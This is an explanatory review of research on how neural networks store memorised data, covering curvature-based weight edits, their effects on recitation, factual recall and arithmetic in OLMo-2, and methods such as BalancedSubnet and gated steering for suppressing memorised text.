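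Here the researchers also varied the data from which they computed the Fisher information. In the first layer, including the mislabelled photos made little difference. In the third-from-last layer, the separation was clear when they used only correctly labelled photos and weaker when they used a sample of the whole training set. When they edited all the layers together, the sharpest directions captured the true task if the data was clean, but mixed true and false labels if it was not.

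The averaging argument partly explains this. In the example above, a mislabelled photo's private direction has a curvature of 0.1 if the photo is in the data and zero if it is not. But needing correctly labelled examples is a serious restriction in practice, because someone who can pick them out already knows which labels are wrong and could retrain the network without the mislabelled ones. Merullo and colleagues drew their 10,000 images from the training set and mention no such filtering, yet their edit worked well. The restriction may therefore depend on the network, the choice of layers or the use of K-FAC.

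### Memorised tasks in a small transformer

In a further experiment, the items to be memorised were not training examples. Each training sequence was a series of pairs. In each pair, the input x was a list of five numbers and the output y was a weighted sum of them, with the same five weights used throughout the sequence. After seeing enough pairs, a model could work out the weights and predict the next y. Doing this from the prompt alone, with no change to the model's own weights, is an example of in-context learning.

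Bernstein and colleagues trained three-block transformers on sequences that used a limited set of tasks, each a list of weights. At first, the models got better at tasks outside this set. With further training, they memorised the tasks in the set and got worse at new ones.

The researchers then edited one component at a time. Keeping only the sharpest directions in the second block's MLP layer made the models worse at the memorised tasks and better at new ones, recovering roughly half of the generalisation they had lost since their best point in training. The same edit to any other component, including every attention layer (which moves information between positions), made the models worse at both.

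A memorised task differs from a memorised photo because many sequences share it. If the training set contains M tasks, each accounts for 1/M of the sequences, so averaging lowers the curvature of its private direction by a factor of M, and M may be far smaller than the number of training examples. The edit still worked, which suggests that low curvature can identify what is stored for a group of examples as well as for a single one.

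### A result that averaging does not predict

To find out which examples produce the curvature in each direction, Bernstein and colleagues used the fact that F is an average of one matrix F_i per example. The contribution of example i to the direction u_k is

c_i = u_kᵀ F_i u_k,

and the share of examples that take part in that direction is roughly

participation ratio = (sum of c_i)² / (n × sum of c_i²).

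With n = 100, the ratio is 1 if all examples contribute equally, 0.2 if only 20 contribute, and 0.01 if only one does.

For the network with noise images, the ratios in the first layer fell by about a factor of ten from the sharpest directions to the flattest. Real photos supplied most of the curvature in the sharpest directions and noise images supplied most of it in the flattest, which matches the averaging argument.

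In the network with flipped labels, mislabelled and correctly labelled photos contributed in a constant ratio across the whole spectrum. If the network stored each wrong label in its own direction, mislabelled photos should have contributed more at the bottom of the spectrum. Yet keeping only the sharpest directions in this layer removed some of the wrong labels.

A further experiment raises doubts about whether even noise images have private directions. Bernstein and colleagues took the Fisher information of a single example and removed its sharpest directions from the network's weights. With ten classes, one example can have at most nine such directions. Removing nine for one noise image lowered accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100% to 75.6%, while accuracy on training photos stayed at 100.0%. The noise images must therefore share many of their directions.

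They can still rank low because they are rare. A direction with a curvature of 10 for all 500 noise images and zero for the 50,000 photos has an average of about 0.1, the same as the private directions in the example above. The ranking here reflects how little of the data uses a direction, not whether only one example uses it.

Mislabelled photos shared much less, since removing nine directions for one of them left 99.8% of the stored wrong labels intact. The network was more likely to lose the targeted photo's label if that label was wrong, and it returned to the true label more often than it kept the false one. Wrong labels are evidently more fragile, even though no part of the spectrum belongs only to mislabelled photos.

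Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, found a difference between the gradients of mislabelled and correctly labelled examples that at first seems incompatible with the constant ratio. They trained a larger network, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 with half the labels wrong, and tracked each example's last-layer gradient. While the network was memorising the wrong labels, the gradients of mislabelled photos spread over about twice as many directions as those of correctly labelled ones. Of the 100 photos that added most to the overall spread at its peak, 95% were mislabelled. Photos with correct labels but high loss added almost nothing, so the effect was not simply due to difficult images.

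The two studies measured different things. Bathula and Joshi used gradients for the training labels, as the empirical Fisher does, so a wrong label directly affects the result until the network fits it. They found that the signal weakened after memorisation. Bernstein and colleagues examined the first layer of a finished network and used the model's own predictions. Wrong labels may pull the weights in unusual directions during training but have much less effect on the final Fisher information.

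### The barcode model

Bernstein and colleagues also analysed a simple linear model that they could solve exactly. Each example has r informative features, which determine the true label, and d "barcode" features, which are random numbers with variance 1 that identify the example but carry no information about its label. The label is a list of r numbers, one for each informative feature, and each number's sign is flipped with some probability.

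A linear regression on this data uses the informative features for the true labels. In a limited number of examples, the barcodes also happen to correlate slightly with the flips, so the regression puts some weight on them. This helps it fit the flipped labels and adds error on new examples. Deleting the barcode weights after training lowers the expected squared error on new, correctly labelled examples by

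noise variance × d / (n − r − d − 1),

where n is the number of training examples and the noise variance is the total over all r label entries. The formula holds when n − r is greater than d + 1.

With n = 1,000, r = 10 and d = 100, the second factor is 100/889, or about 0.11. If each label entry is +1 or −1 and flips with a probability of 10%, its noise variance is 0.36, and the total over the 10 entries is 3.6. Deleting the barcode weights then lowers the error by about 0.4. With 10,000 examples, the second factor is about 0.01, because chance correlations shrink as the data grows.

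This model also explains the constant ratio. Every example has the same kind of barcode, whether its label is right or wrong, and the curvature of a linear regression depends only on the features. Mislabelled examples therefore contribute to every direction in proportion to their number. The regression stores what it has memorised in the weights it gives to the barcodes, and these weights push the prediction for a flipped example towards its false label. The barcode directions rank low because barcodes vary less than strong informative features, not because only mislabelled examples use them. In photos, the equivalent of a barcode would be incidental detail, such as the exact texture of a background, which every photo has and which a network can use to recognise one particular image.

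The model is simpler than a real network. It has fewer weights per output than training examples, and the barcodes can absorb only about a tenth of the noise in the example above, while ResNet-20 fitted every wrong label. Benign overfitting, by contrast, requires far more weak directions than examples. Bernstein and colleagues note that the condition of having fewer weights per output than examples applies only to the local model, so it doesn't limit the total number of weights in a larger network.

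Deleting the barcodes is easy when one knows which features they are. Curvature has to find them from the data, and this can fail. Although every barcode feature has a true variance of 1, the variances measured along different directions in a finite sample scatter around that value. With the numbers above, they range from about 0.5 to 1.7. An informative feature stands out from this scatter only if its own variance is greater than

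1 + √(d / (n − r)),

which is 1.32 here. A feature with a variance of 2 gets a direction more or less to itself. A feature with a variance of 1.2 is just as real, but its direction mixes with those of the barcodes, and an edit that removes the barcodes removes much of this feature too. Loftus describes the same threshold from random matrix theory, as the point at which a learned pattern becomes visible among the eigenvalues of a weight matrix.

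Whether the edit helps therefore depends on how much noise there is to remove. When few labels are flipped, the model predicts best with all its directions intact, because removing any of them hurts accuracy more by discarding weak true features than it helps by reducing noise. At higher flip rates, the model predicts best with an intermediate number of directions. Random labels had lowered the vision transformer's accuracy by around ten points, so the edit had a lot to recover. In a network trained on mostly correct data, the edit has less accuracy to recover but can still remove the same weak features.

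## Removing low-curvature weights from a language model

A pretrained language model has no planted errors to remove, so the main question is what else the edit removes along with memorised text. When Merullo and colleagues applied their curvature edit to such a model in October 2025, it damaged factual recall and arithmetic as well as recitation. The loss of arithmetic has attracted the most attention, and its cause is still disputed.

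### The model and the test passages

Merullo and colleagues used the 7-billion-weight and 1-billion-weight versions of OLMo-2. Its developers publish the training data, so anyone can check what the model was trained on. The researchers computed the K-FAC statistics from about 20 million tokens of text of the same kind.

Each MLP layer in OLMo-2 has three weight matrices instead of the usual two. The "gate" and "up" matrices each transform the layer's input. The model applies a non-linear function to the gate matrix's result, multiplies it element by element with the up matrix's result, and uses the "down" matrix to turn the product into the layer's output. In the larger model, which has 32 layers, the researchers edited the gate and up matrices of layers 23, 24 and 25, keeping 60% of the total curvature in each matrix.

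To measure recitation, the researchers collected 1,000 passages from the training data for which the model, given 64 tokens, could reproduce the next 48 exactly. They removed near-duplicates, used half of the passages to tune the edits and kept the other half for testing. A second test set, not used for tuning, contained 512 historical quotations for which the model had to supply the last eight tokens.

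### How memorised text activates the layers

Before editing any weights, Merullo and colleagues sorted each layer's input directions by curvature and measured how strongly memorised and ordinary text activated them. At layer 22, memorised text activated the bottom half of the spectrum 23.1% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the top tenth 26% more strongly. In the bands between, the difference shifted towards ordinary text as curvature increased.

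Singular value decomposition, which sorts directions by the size of the weights, also showed differences in some layers, but not in a consistent order. In the last layer, the top tenth of its directions responded 26% more strongly to memorised text, the opposite of what we would expect if large weights carried general patterns.

Differences of about a quarter are much smaller than separate storage would produce. Ordinary and memorised text both activate both halves of the spectrum, so removing the bottom should do some damage to everything the model does, and the most to recitation.

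### What the edit removed

The researchers compared their edit with singular value truncation and with BalancedSubnet, a method that uses known memorised passages to learn which weights to switch off. They tuned the three methods to have similar effects on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 19 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely tokens.

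| Model and edit | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| 7B, curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| 7B, singular value truncation | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| 1B, unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |
| 1B, curvature edit | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
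| 1B, singular value truncation | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |

All three methods nearly eliminated recitation of the training passages. The quotations are a better test because they are a different kind of text from the passages used for tuning. After BalancedSubnet, the 7B model could still recite 60% of the quotations, compared with 16.1% after the curvature edit. This suggests that the curvature edit affects something many memorised texts share, whereas BalancedSubnet mostly suppresses texts like those it was tuned on.

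Exact matching overstates the effect a little. When Merullo and colleagues also counted outputs that were at least a 75% match to the original, the match rate after the curvature edit rose to 8.8% for training passages and 23.8% for quotations.

Perplexity rose considerably, from 19.04 to 22.84. This 20% increase means that the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token drops from about 5.3% to 4.4%. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more, but it changed the model's top predictions less. On a score of 0 to 1 for how far the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same, it got 0.97, while the other two methods both got 0.91.

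The edited models' outputs differ in a way that the scores don't measure. After BalancedSubnet, the 7B model often responded to a memorised prefix by repeating the word "measure" over and over. After the curvature edit, it usually wrote something plausible. Given the opening words of the first Harry Potter novel, it placed the Dursleys' house in London before returning to the original wording. It no longer reproduced the second line of the witches' chant from *Macbeth*, but it still continued the preamble to the US Constitution correctly and named Paris as the capital of France.

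The preamble may have survived because so many documents contain it, as the averaging argument predicts for heavily repeated text. (The *Macbeth* chant is also widely quoted, so a handful of samples can't settle the point.)

Merullo and colleagues also ran a stress test from Huang, Yang and Potts that changes the position of the prompt. After the curvature edit, the test raised the average length of an exact match from 6.6 tokens to 13.3. For two older methods, it had risen from 19 to 35 and from 23 to 36. Merullo and colleagues conclude that their edit is more robust. This is true of the number of tokens recovered, but the match length doubled, a larger relative increase than with either older method.

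They don't claim to have removed memories completely, and they expect some to resurface after further training. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) shows the same problem with a different editing method, MEMIT, which can stop a model from reciting a text but leave traces of it inside. On a test model with nine memorised passages, MEMIT pushed recall four orders of magnitude below that of the base model. But a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, could still detect the signature of memorisation as well as before.

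### From logic to recitation

The researchers then gave the edited 7B model a range of standard tests and calculated the share of its original score that it kept.

| Kind of task | Share of score kept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Boolean expressions: 76.4% → 81.2% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% | TriviaQA with a source text: 76.0% → 72.0% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% | TriviaQA without a source text: 78.0% → 64.8% |
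| Arithmetic | 66–74% | GSM8K word problems: 67.5% → 44.7% |
| Recitation | 3–16% | Training passages: 99.9% → 3.4% |

TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, allows the most controlled comparison because it was used both with and without a relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt. The edited model kept 95% of its original score with the page and 83% when it had to answer from memory. The edit therefore seems to harm retrieval of facts from the weights much more than the ability to understand a question and find the answer in a text.

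In the three edited layers, memorised text activated the bottom half of the spectrum about 1.6 times as strongly as questions from OpenBookQA, a science test on which the edited model did almost as well as before. Simple sums activated the bottom of the spectrum more strongly than ordinary text did. Ranking the tasks by this activation gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how much the edit damaged them, which makes it less likely that the arithmetic result is an accident of how the researchers scored the tests.

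The percentages depend on the choice of tests. In BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the model's score for multistep arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, so it kept only 40% of its original score. It kept 63% for counting objects. Both are below the range for arithmetic in the table. The model keeps its ability at logic after the edit, but there is little evidence that the edit improves it. The model answered only 12 more of 250 questions correctly on Boolean expressions and 11 more on logical deduction with three objects, and it answered 6 fewer correctly on deduction with seven objects.

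Guessing also affects the comparison, because a model that has lost an ability entirely still scores 50% on a test with two options but zero on a test of recitation. The model's score on Winogrande, a commonsense test with two options, fell from 77.2% to 75.5%, so it kept 98% of its score but 94% of the part above chance. Its score on the mathematics section of MMLU-Pro, which usually offers ten options, fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, so it kept 68% of its score but only about 44% of the part above chance. Correcting for guessing widens the gap between arithmetic and most other abilities.

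### Common and rare facts

Closed-book recall declined most for the rarest relations. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 kinds of factual relation. Accuracy changed by a few points at most for common ones, such as the largest city in a country or the lead singer of a band. For the rarest, such as the chief executive of a company, it fell by as much as 78% of its original level.

The ordering by frequency is approximate. The researchers took it from an earlier OLMo model trained on different data, and it ranks relations by how simple a structure that model had formed for them, which tends to correlate with frequency. But other work on OLMo suggests a similar pattern. Ai2, the institute that develops the models, describes a study in which researchers applied standard unlearning methods to Olmo-7B and found that more frequent knowledge was harder to erase.

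This is the pattern we would expect from averaging. Many documents mention the largest city in France, so whatever directions the model uses for that fact affect the loss often, whereas few documents name the head of a particular company. Neither fact follows from a rule, yet the edit spares the first and removes the second. Curvature here separates common from rare information more directly than it separates general from memorised information.

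### Why arithmetic fails

One GSM8K problem shows how narrow the damage can be. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models both worked out, in identical words, that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse has 160, and both wrote down the sum 20 + 80 + 160. The original model gave the correct total, 260, but the edited one gave 220.

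The edited model interpreted the problem correctly, laid out the steps and got both multiplications right. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from Goodfire, where Merullo and colleagues did the work, cites this and similar cases as a sign that the lower mathematics scores come largely from calculation errors. The computer science section of MMLU-Pro supports this reading, since its score hardly changed (26.1% before the edit, 26.3% after). Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that other answers differed more from the originals.

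They also give an example of the opposite effect, in which the edited model corrects an error in logic. The task is to evaluate "False or not (True) and False", which is false. The original model answered true and the edited model answered false. But in its working, the edited model grouped the expression wrongly and evaluated "False or not (True)" as true. It reached the right answer despite these mistakes, so the example is poor evidence of better reasoning.

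There are two main explanations for the arithmetic errors. The model may have memorised sums, as people memorise multiplication tables, so that the edit deletes the answers. Or it may calculate them with a mechanism that relies on precise, rarely used directions, which the edit removes. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, summed up the paper by Merullo and colleagues as showing that "Math requires a lot of memorization", but they consider both explanations possible and say that low-curvature directions could contain "precise and sophisticated structure".

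The paper's tests don't show which of the two explanations is right. The simplest test used addition and subtraction with two-digit numbers, which form only 8,100 ordered pairs. A model with 7 billion weights could easily store the answers for all of them. Five-digit sums would be a better test, because the model could have seen only a tiny fraction of them.

The comparison with BalancedSubnet shows that a model can lose the ability to recite a large set of passages without losing much of its arithmetic ability. BalancedSubnet cut recitation of the training passages to 6.0%, while the model kept 90% of its GSM8K score and 93% of its multistep arithmetic score. The method did worse than the curvature edit on other tasks, such as understanding sentences about sports, where the score dropped from 84.0% to 66.4%. It also left most of the quotations intact, so it may have missed the part of memorisation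 that overlaps with arithmetic.

Research on other models has found mechanisms that look like calculation. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes an experiment by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark in which language models added every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. The models represented each number partly as a set of waves, including one with period 2, which distinguishes even from odd, and one with period 10, which tracks the last digit. Small networks learn a similar method for clock arithmetic.

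Some of the same researchers at Goodfire, including Merullo, later studied addition in Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size to OLMo-2 7B. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that the model uses one general mechanism for several tasks. When asked which month comes six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It doesn't count around a twelve-month circle, even though its internal representations of the months form one.

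In *Algorithms in a real LLM*, Yudin independently reproduced part of this result. He trained probes at layer 18 to read a number's position in cycles of length 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Feucht and colleagues had found that such probes, trained only on addition problems, also worked on questions about weekdays and months. If the model had memorised each sum separately, there would be no obvious reason for a month question to activate the same representation as a plain addition.

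Such a mechanism could easily be fragile. *The Shape of Addition* attributes errors in sums of several numbers to small amounts of internal noise. The model represents the carry as a continuous quantity and then converts it to a whole digit, so a slight disturbance can push the result over a threshold. But the sheep problem does not fit this account very well. In 20 + 80 + 160, the tens add up to 16, so the model must write 6 and carry 1. The edited model's answer, 220, has the right hundreds digit, which includes the carry, but the wrong tens digit.

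The results from Llama don't prove that OLMo-2 adds in the same way, and nobody has shown that the curvature edit damages such a mechanism. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also questions whether models really rely on the addition circuits found so far, because even advanced models have difficulty with carrying, which is essential to addition. The paper reports no consensus on whether language models reason abstractly or depend on memorisation and rules of thumb, and suggests that they do a mixture of both.

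Averaging could explain the result even if arithmetic is not memorised. Suppose a grammatical direction has a curvature of 1 for every token, while a general adding mechanism has a curvature of 10 but is active for only one token in 1,000, giving an average of 0.01. A direction used to recite a particular passage, with the same curvature of 10 but active for only one token in a million, has an average of 0.00001. Arithmetic then falls between grammar and recitation, as in the experiment, purely because ordinary text contains few sums. Logic puzzles are also rare, but their rules are in the prompt, so the model may be able to solve them with the mechanisms it uses to follow any text.

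A researcher could test whether a model has a general adding mechanism or stores individual sums by recomputing the curvature from text in which 10% of tokens involve addition, then repeating the edit. A general mechanism's average curvature would rise from 0.01 to 1, so the edit should leave it in place. If the model instead stored 8,100 sums in separate directions, each direction would account for only a small share of the increase and average about 0.0001, so the edit should still remove them.

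### What curvature adds

Singular value truncation needs no data or curvature estimate, yet it did about as well as the curvature edit on the 7B model. It left slightly fewer training passages memorized and gave a slightly lower perplexity. The curvature edit did better on the quotations, but only by about seven out of 512, which could be chance.

The curvature edit has a clearer advantage on the 1B model, where it left 27.7% of quotations, against 39.6% for truncation, at a slightly lower perplexity. Merullo and colleagues also mention that truncation can produce text with missing function words or incoherent phrases, though they saw this in only two of their samples. Their stronger argument is that the curvature spectrum is easier to interpret, because the response to memorised text changes steadily from one end to the other.

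Their benchmark tables compare the curvature edit only with BalancedSubnet, so they don't show whether truncation would produce the same order of abilities, from logic to recitation. If it did, the order would reflect how fragile each ability is more than it reflects curvature. Recitation seems easy to disrupt. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that removing redundant attention heads, the units that move information between positions, suppresses recitation in two Pythia models and GPT-2-XL. That method changes a different part of the network and doesn't require measuring curvature.

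The claim that the curvature edit needs no labelled examples also needs qualifying, because Merullo and colleagues used some to choose its settings. As with the image classifier, someone has to choose which layers to edit and what share of the curvature to keep. They tried thresholds from 60% to 90% on various combinations of up to three layers, and used passages known to be memorised to see which settings worked. They say this in a footnote and hope a better understanding will make the labels unnecessary. Goodfire similarly suggests that future versions could choose the settings from statistics of the data alone.

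This weakens the comparison with BalancedSubnet less than it might seem, because both methods had access to the same 500 passages and neither had access to the quotations. Making a few choices about layers and thresholds also leaves much less room for overfitting than making a choice about every weight. But applying the edit to a new model would require repeating the search, and the best layers differed by method, with truncation working best in layer 21 alone.

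### Whether the result holds for other models

Both versions of OLMo-2 come from the same developer and model family, and results about memorisation do not always carry over to other models. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a different edit, which had an advantage over a rival method, REVS, on OLMo-7B. But REVS left less memorised text recoverable on OLMo-1B, SmolLM-360M and Llama2-7B. Neither method was best on every model at either suppressing memorised text or leaving other text unaffected.

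No independent group appears to have published a replication of the curvature edit on a pretrained language model by December 2026. One public project, *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, was meant to reproduce it on the 1B model, but the only results listed are expected values copied from the original paper. Its instructions also name an older OLMo model instead of OLMo-2, and specify layers 11 to 13, which were chosen by scaling down the layer positions used in the 7B model.

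The project proposes a useful variation that multiplies each component's curvature by the square of its weight to estimate the damage from deleting that component. If this version suppressed recitation equally well with a smaller rise in perplexity, the original edit would be removing more than it needs to.

Bernstein and colleagues ran the closest independent test, on small image networks and toy transformers, and found the effect in some layers but not others. They point out a gap in the theory that also matters for language models. Curvature describes the effect of small changes to the weights, but the edit sets whole components to zero, which can be a large change. They suggest that many large changes to the weights may correspond to small changes in what the model does, but leave this for future work. They also warn that the separation between layers may look quite different in larger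 models, especially when the memorised content has meaning or is spread over many examples, as facts are.

### The "cognitive core"

Goodfire's explainer quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy to illustrate the question of how much a model's abilities depend on memorisation. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karpathy said that AI agents are poor at tasks unlike anything on the internet and might do better with less knowledge. He wanted researchers to find ways to remove some of that knowledge and keep what he called the "cognitive core".

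The edit supports one part of this idea. The model could still reason logically and answer open-book questions after losing most of its ability to recite training text, so a model doesn't need to recite its training text to reason at the level of OLMo-2 7B. Bernstein and colleagues also think their results support the possibility of "intelligent yet ignorant" models, which can reason without knowing particular facts.

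But the edited model still had much of its knowledge, keeping 74% to 86% of its closed-book scores. It also lost a good part of its arithmetic ability, which most people would probably want in a cognitive core. It did not become more intelligent, as its average fell from 49.9% to 47.5% on BIG-Bench Hard and from 29.9% to 27.3% on MMLU-Pro. Karpathy suggested that less knowledge would improve agents on unfamiliar tasks, but none of these tests involved agents.

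The edit doesn't make the model smaller, either. The edited matrices keep the same dimensions and, unlike truncated ones, still have full rank, so no smaller pair of matrices could reproduce them exactly. Merullo and colleagues say only that their results might point towards training smaller models that specialise in reasoning. Goodfire calls the method "not yet mature" and suggests training a few useful abilities, such as arithmetic, back into the model after the edit. It also asks where advanced mathematics, which depends more on reasoning than on calculation, would fall in a more capable model.

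## Looking for memorised text in layers, neurons and directions

The curvature edit sorts a layer's weights by how much they matter across a large sample of data. A more direct approach is to start from a memorised item and search for the part of the network that stores it. Researchers have searched among layers, neurons, single weights and directions in the activations. Their main tools are probes and ablation, which switches off part of a network to see what the network can no longer do. Some have also tried training networks to store memorised items in a place chosen in advance.

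### Layers and neurons in image networks

Several early studies concluded that the first layers of an image network generalise and the last few memorise. Maini, Mozer and colleagues tested this in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), using networks trained with 10% of the images mislabelled.

They first reset one layer's weights to their values at an earlier point in training and left the other layers alone. Until the 30th of 50 passes through the data, the networks gave the wrong label for fewer than 20% of the mislabelled images. Resetting a late layer to a point before then had little effect, though it should have erased most of the wrong labels if that layer stored them. The layers that mattered differed between networks, and were much the same for correctly labelled images as for mislabelled ones.

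They then reset one layer to its random starting weights and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images, with the rest of the network frozen. For most layers, the network went back to giving nearly all the wrong labels, although the new layer had never trained on them, so the other layers must have held enough information to produce them. If the wrong labels don't come back, the layer may have stored them, or retraining may have found different weights that fit the correctly labelled images equally well. When one layer of a network trained on MNIST digits was retrained, the network gave the wrong labels for more than 70% of the mislabelled images partway through, but for less than 10% by the end.

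Maini and colleagues also found that, in every layer, the mislabelled tenth of the data produced about as large a gradient as the other nine tenths, in nearly the opposite direction. They take this as a sign that learning the wrong labels interferes with learning the right ones. However, the total gradient was much smaller than either part, which is only possible if the parts are similar in size and nearly opposite in direction, so these two findings are not separate pieces of evidence.

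The search for neurons gave a more positive result. For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 photos, a program switched off the most important neurons for that photo one at a time until the network's answer changed. In convolutional layers, each removal switched off a whole channel, a group of neurons that detect the same feature in different parts of the image. Changing the answer took 5.1 removals on average for a mislabelled photo and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. Accuracy on the other photos was also about 10 percentage points higher after the removals for a mislabelled photo than after those for a correctly labelled one. In both cases, the neurons were scattered over many layers.

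Maini and colleagues conclude that a few neurons in various layers hold each memorised label. The low count could also mean that such labels are fragile. The rest of the network has learned features that favour the true label, so a small disturbance may be enough to make the network predict it. For a correctly labelled photo, the same features support the stored answer, so the program has to remove more neurons to change it. The count doesn't show which explanation is right, but it still helps to identify mislabelled photos. In a random pair of one mislabelled and one correctly labelled photo, the mislabelled one needs fewer removals about 89% of the time. This figure, known as the AUC, was 87% and 93% for two existing methods based on when a network learns or forgets each example.

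The results were less clear-cut for correctly labelled photos that look unusual, which a network also has to memorise. When Maini and colleagues retrained any single layer without these photos, the network still classified all of them correctly.

### Recited text in language models

Ting-Yun Chang, Jesse Thomason and Robin Jia developed two tests for methods meant to locate memorised text in a language model. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) summarises them. In the first, INJ, the experimenters write a text into a small set of chosen weights, so they know which weights a method should identify. In the second, DEL, the location is unknown, so they switch off the neurons that a method identifies for a memorised passage and measure what the model forgets. Some methods found neurons that contribute to recitation, but switching these off often affected other memorised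 passages too.

Huang and colleagues doubted that models keep memorised text in a separate store. Starting from saved copies of Pythia, a family of open language models, they trained a control model on the original data and a treatment model on the same data with new passages inserted at regular intervals. The passages were 100 texts of 256 tokens that appeared online after Pythia's training data had been collected, and versions of those texts with the tokens shuffled. Any difference between the two models is therefore due to the inserted passages.

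The 6.9-billion-weight model did not memorise a passage after training on it only once. With a batch size of 128, it could then reproduce at most about 12 tokens of the passage, or 5 if the tokens were shuffled. Larger batches reduced this number, and Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024. The researchers also examined rare passages that Pythia seemed to have memorised. More than half were templates whose variable parts were already in the prompt, and most of the others were variants of common texts or followed an obvious pattern, such as a number sequence.

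Model copies saved later in training, which are better at predicting text in general, memorised longer stretches of the inserted passages. Nearly all the models also memorised ordinary passages better than shuffled ones. Shuffled passages are full of unusual token strings, so they should have been easier to memorise if models looked up each passage by such a string.

To find out which memorised tokens depend on the prompt, Huang and colleagues replaced the model's activations at one prompt token and one layer with activations from a random text, then checked whether the next token of the recited passage changed. They repeated this for every prompt token and layer. Only some of the memorised tokens depended on the prompt, and the share fell as the recitation went on. They conclude that the model produces the rest through ordinary language prediction. After "Four score and seven years", for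 example, a model can add "ago" with almost no memory of the Gettysburg Address.

This is good evidence that recitation relies on general language ability, but the test may miss some dependence on the prompt. If either of two prompt tokens is enough to trigger the passage, replacing only one of them does not change the output.

Researchers also disagree on which type of layer matters most. Huang and colleagues cite one study that located recited text in MLP layers and another that located it in attention heads. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) considers only attention. It trains an image-recognition network to classify types of memorisation from the attention weights of three Pythia models, then examines what the classifier relies on. The paper acknowledges that this method is indirect. The classifier could be using attention patterns that accompany recitation without causing it.

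### Masks over single weights

Two passages can share a neuron and still depend on different weights within it, so searching among individual weights might separate them better. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) introduced BalancedSubnet, the method compared with the curvature edit in the previous section. It gives every weight a score that determines whether the weight is kept or set to zero. Gradient descent adjusts the scores, but not the weights, to raise the loss on passages known to be memorised while keeping the loss low on other text.

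The second aim distinguishes BalancedSubnet from a simpler method, Subnet. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) tested both methods on small models that had been trained on arithmetic and had memorised sequences that followed a planted trigger. Both methods stopped the models from reproducing these sequences, but Subnet lowered their accuracy on arithmetic from 97% to 29%, while BalancedSubnet lowered it only to 92%. Many of the weights needed for the memorised sequences were evidently needed for arithmetic too.

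*Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* compared 17 ways of reducing memorisation, judged BalancedSubnet the best, and reported that methods developed on small models also worked on two Pythia models without adjustment. Zhang and colleagues had less success with the larger of the two:

| Method | Recited, 2.8B | Perplexity, 2.8B | Recited, 6.9B | Perplexity, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 21.8 | 89.3% | 19.5 |
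| Hard Concrete | 44.6% | 21.4 | 87.6% | 17.6 |
| Slimming | 14.5% | 23.4 | 33.5% | 18.9 |
| BalancedSubnet | 5.9% | 31.5 | 86.7% | 17.2 |
| Gated steering | 6.9% | 28.3 | 7.0% | 29.2 |

Hard Concrete and Slimming are neuron-level methods from Chang, Thomason and Jia. On the 6.9B model, BalancedSubnet hardly reduced recitation and slightly improved the prediction of ordinary text, which suggests that its second aim outweighed the first. A different balance might have worked, since the same method cut recitation to 6% in OLMo-2 7B. Slimming removed more than half of the larger model's recitation with no rise in perplexity, whereas every method in the table that got recitation below 10% raised perplexity by about 30% or more.

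### Correcting the model only at some tokens

Gated steering is Zhang and colleagues' own method. It leaves the weights alone and changes the model's activations as it writes, but only at some tokens. To find tokens that the model has probably memorised, the researchers compare it with a reference model that has had less exposure to the passage:

signal = log P(token | model) − log P(token | reference).

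If both models give "is" a probability of 0.9 after "Her phone number", the signal is zero. If the model gives the correct next digits a probability of 0.95 and the reference model gives them 0.001, the signal is ln(950), or about 6.9. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the 10% of tokens with the highest signal accounted for 30% to 89% of the total positive signal. This fits the finding by Huang and colleagues that a model needs to memorise only part of a passage to recite all of it.

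Signals from a 2.8B model also identified the tokens that a 6.9B model had gained most from seeing in training, with an AUC of 0.95. The model's confidence in each token did no better than guessing (0.48). A high signal at a single token can still reflect something useful that the model learned and the reference did not.

The method then works as follows:

1. For tokens with a positive signal, record the activations h at one layer, and the gradient g of the log probability with respect to h.
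2. Add up the products h gᵀ over these tokens to get a matrix M.
3. Find a "probe" direction u and a "steer" direction v that make uᵀMv as large as possible. Scale u so that its average squared response to the other tokens is about 1. Singular value decomposition gives the answer directly.
4. As the model generates text, compute s = uᵀh at each token. If s is larger than a threshold, positive or negative, replace h with h − βsv, where β sets the strength.

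The third step follows from a first-order approximation. Changing h by −βsv changes the log probability by about −βs(gᵀv). Added up over the high-signal tokens, this is −βuᵀMv, so the largest uᵀMv gives the largest reduction. (The Pythia figures come from a variant that takes its directions from the difference between high-signal and low-signal tokens.)

In the small arithmetic models, the method eliminated recitation and left accuracy at 97%. In small language models, applying the correction only above the threshold lowered perplexity by 2.4 to 4.1 points compared with applying it everywhere.

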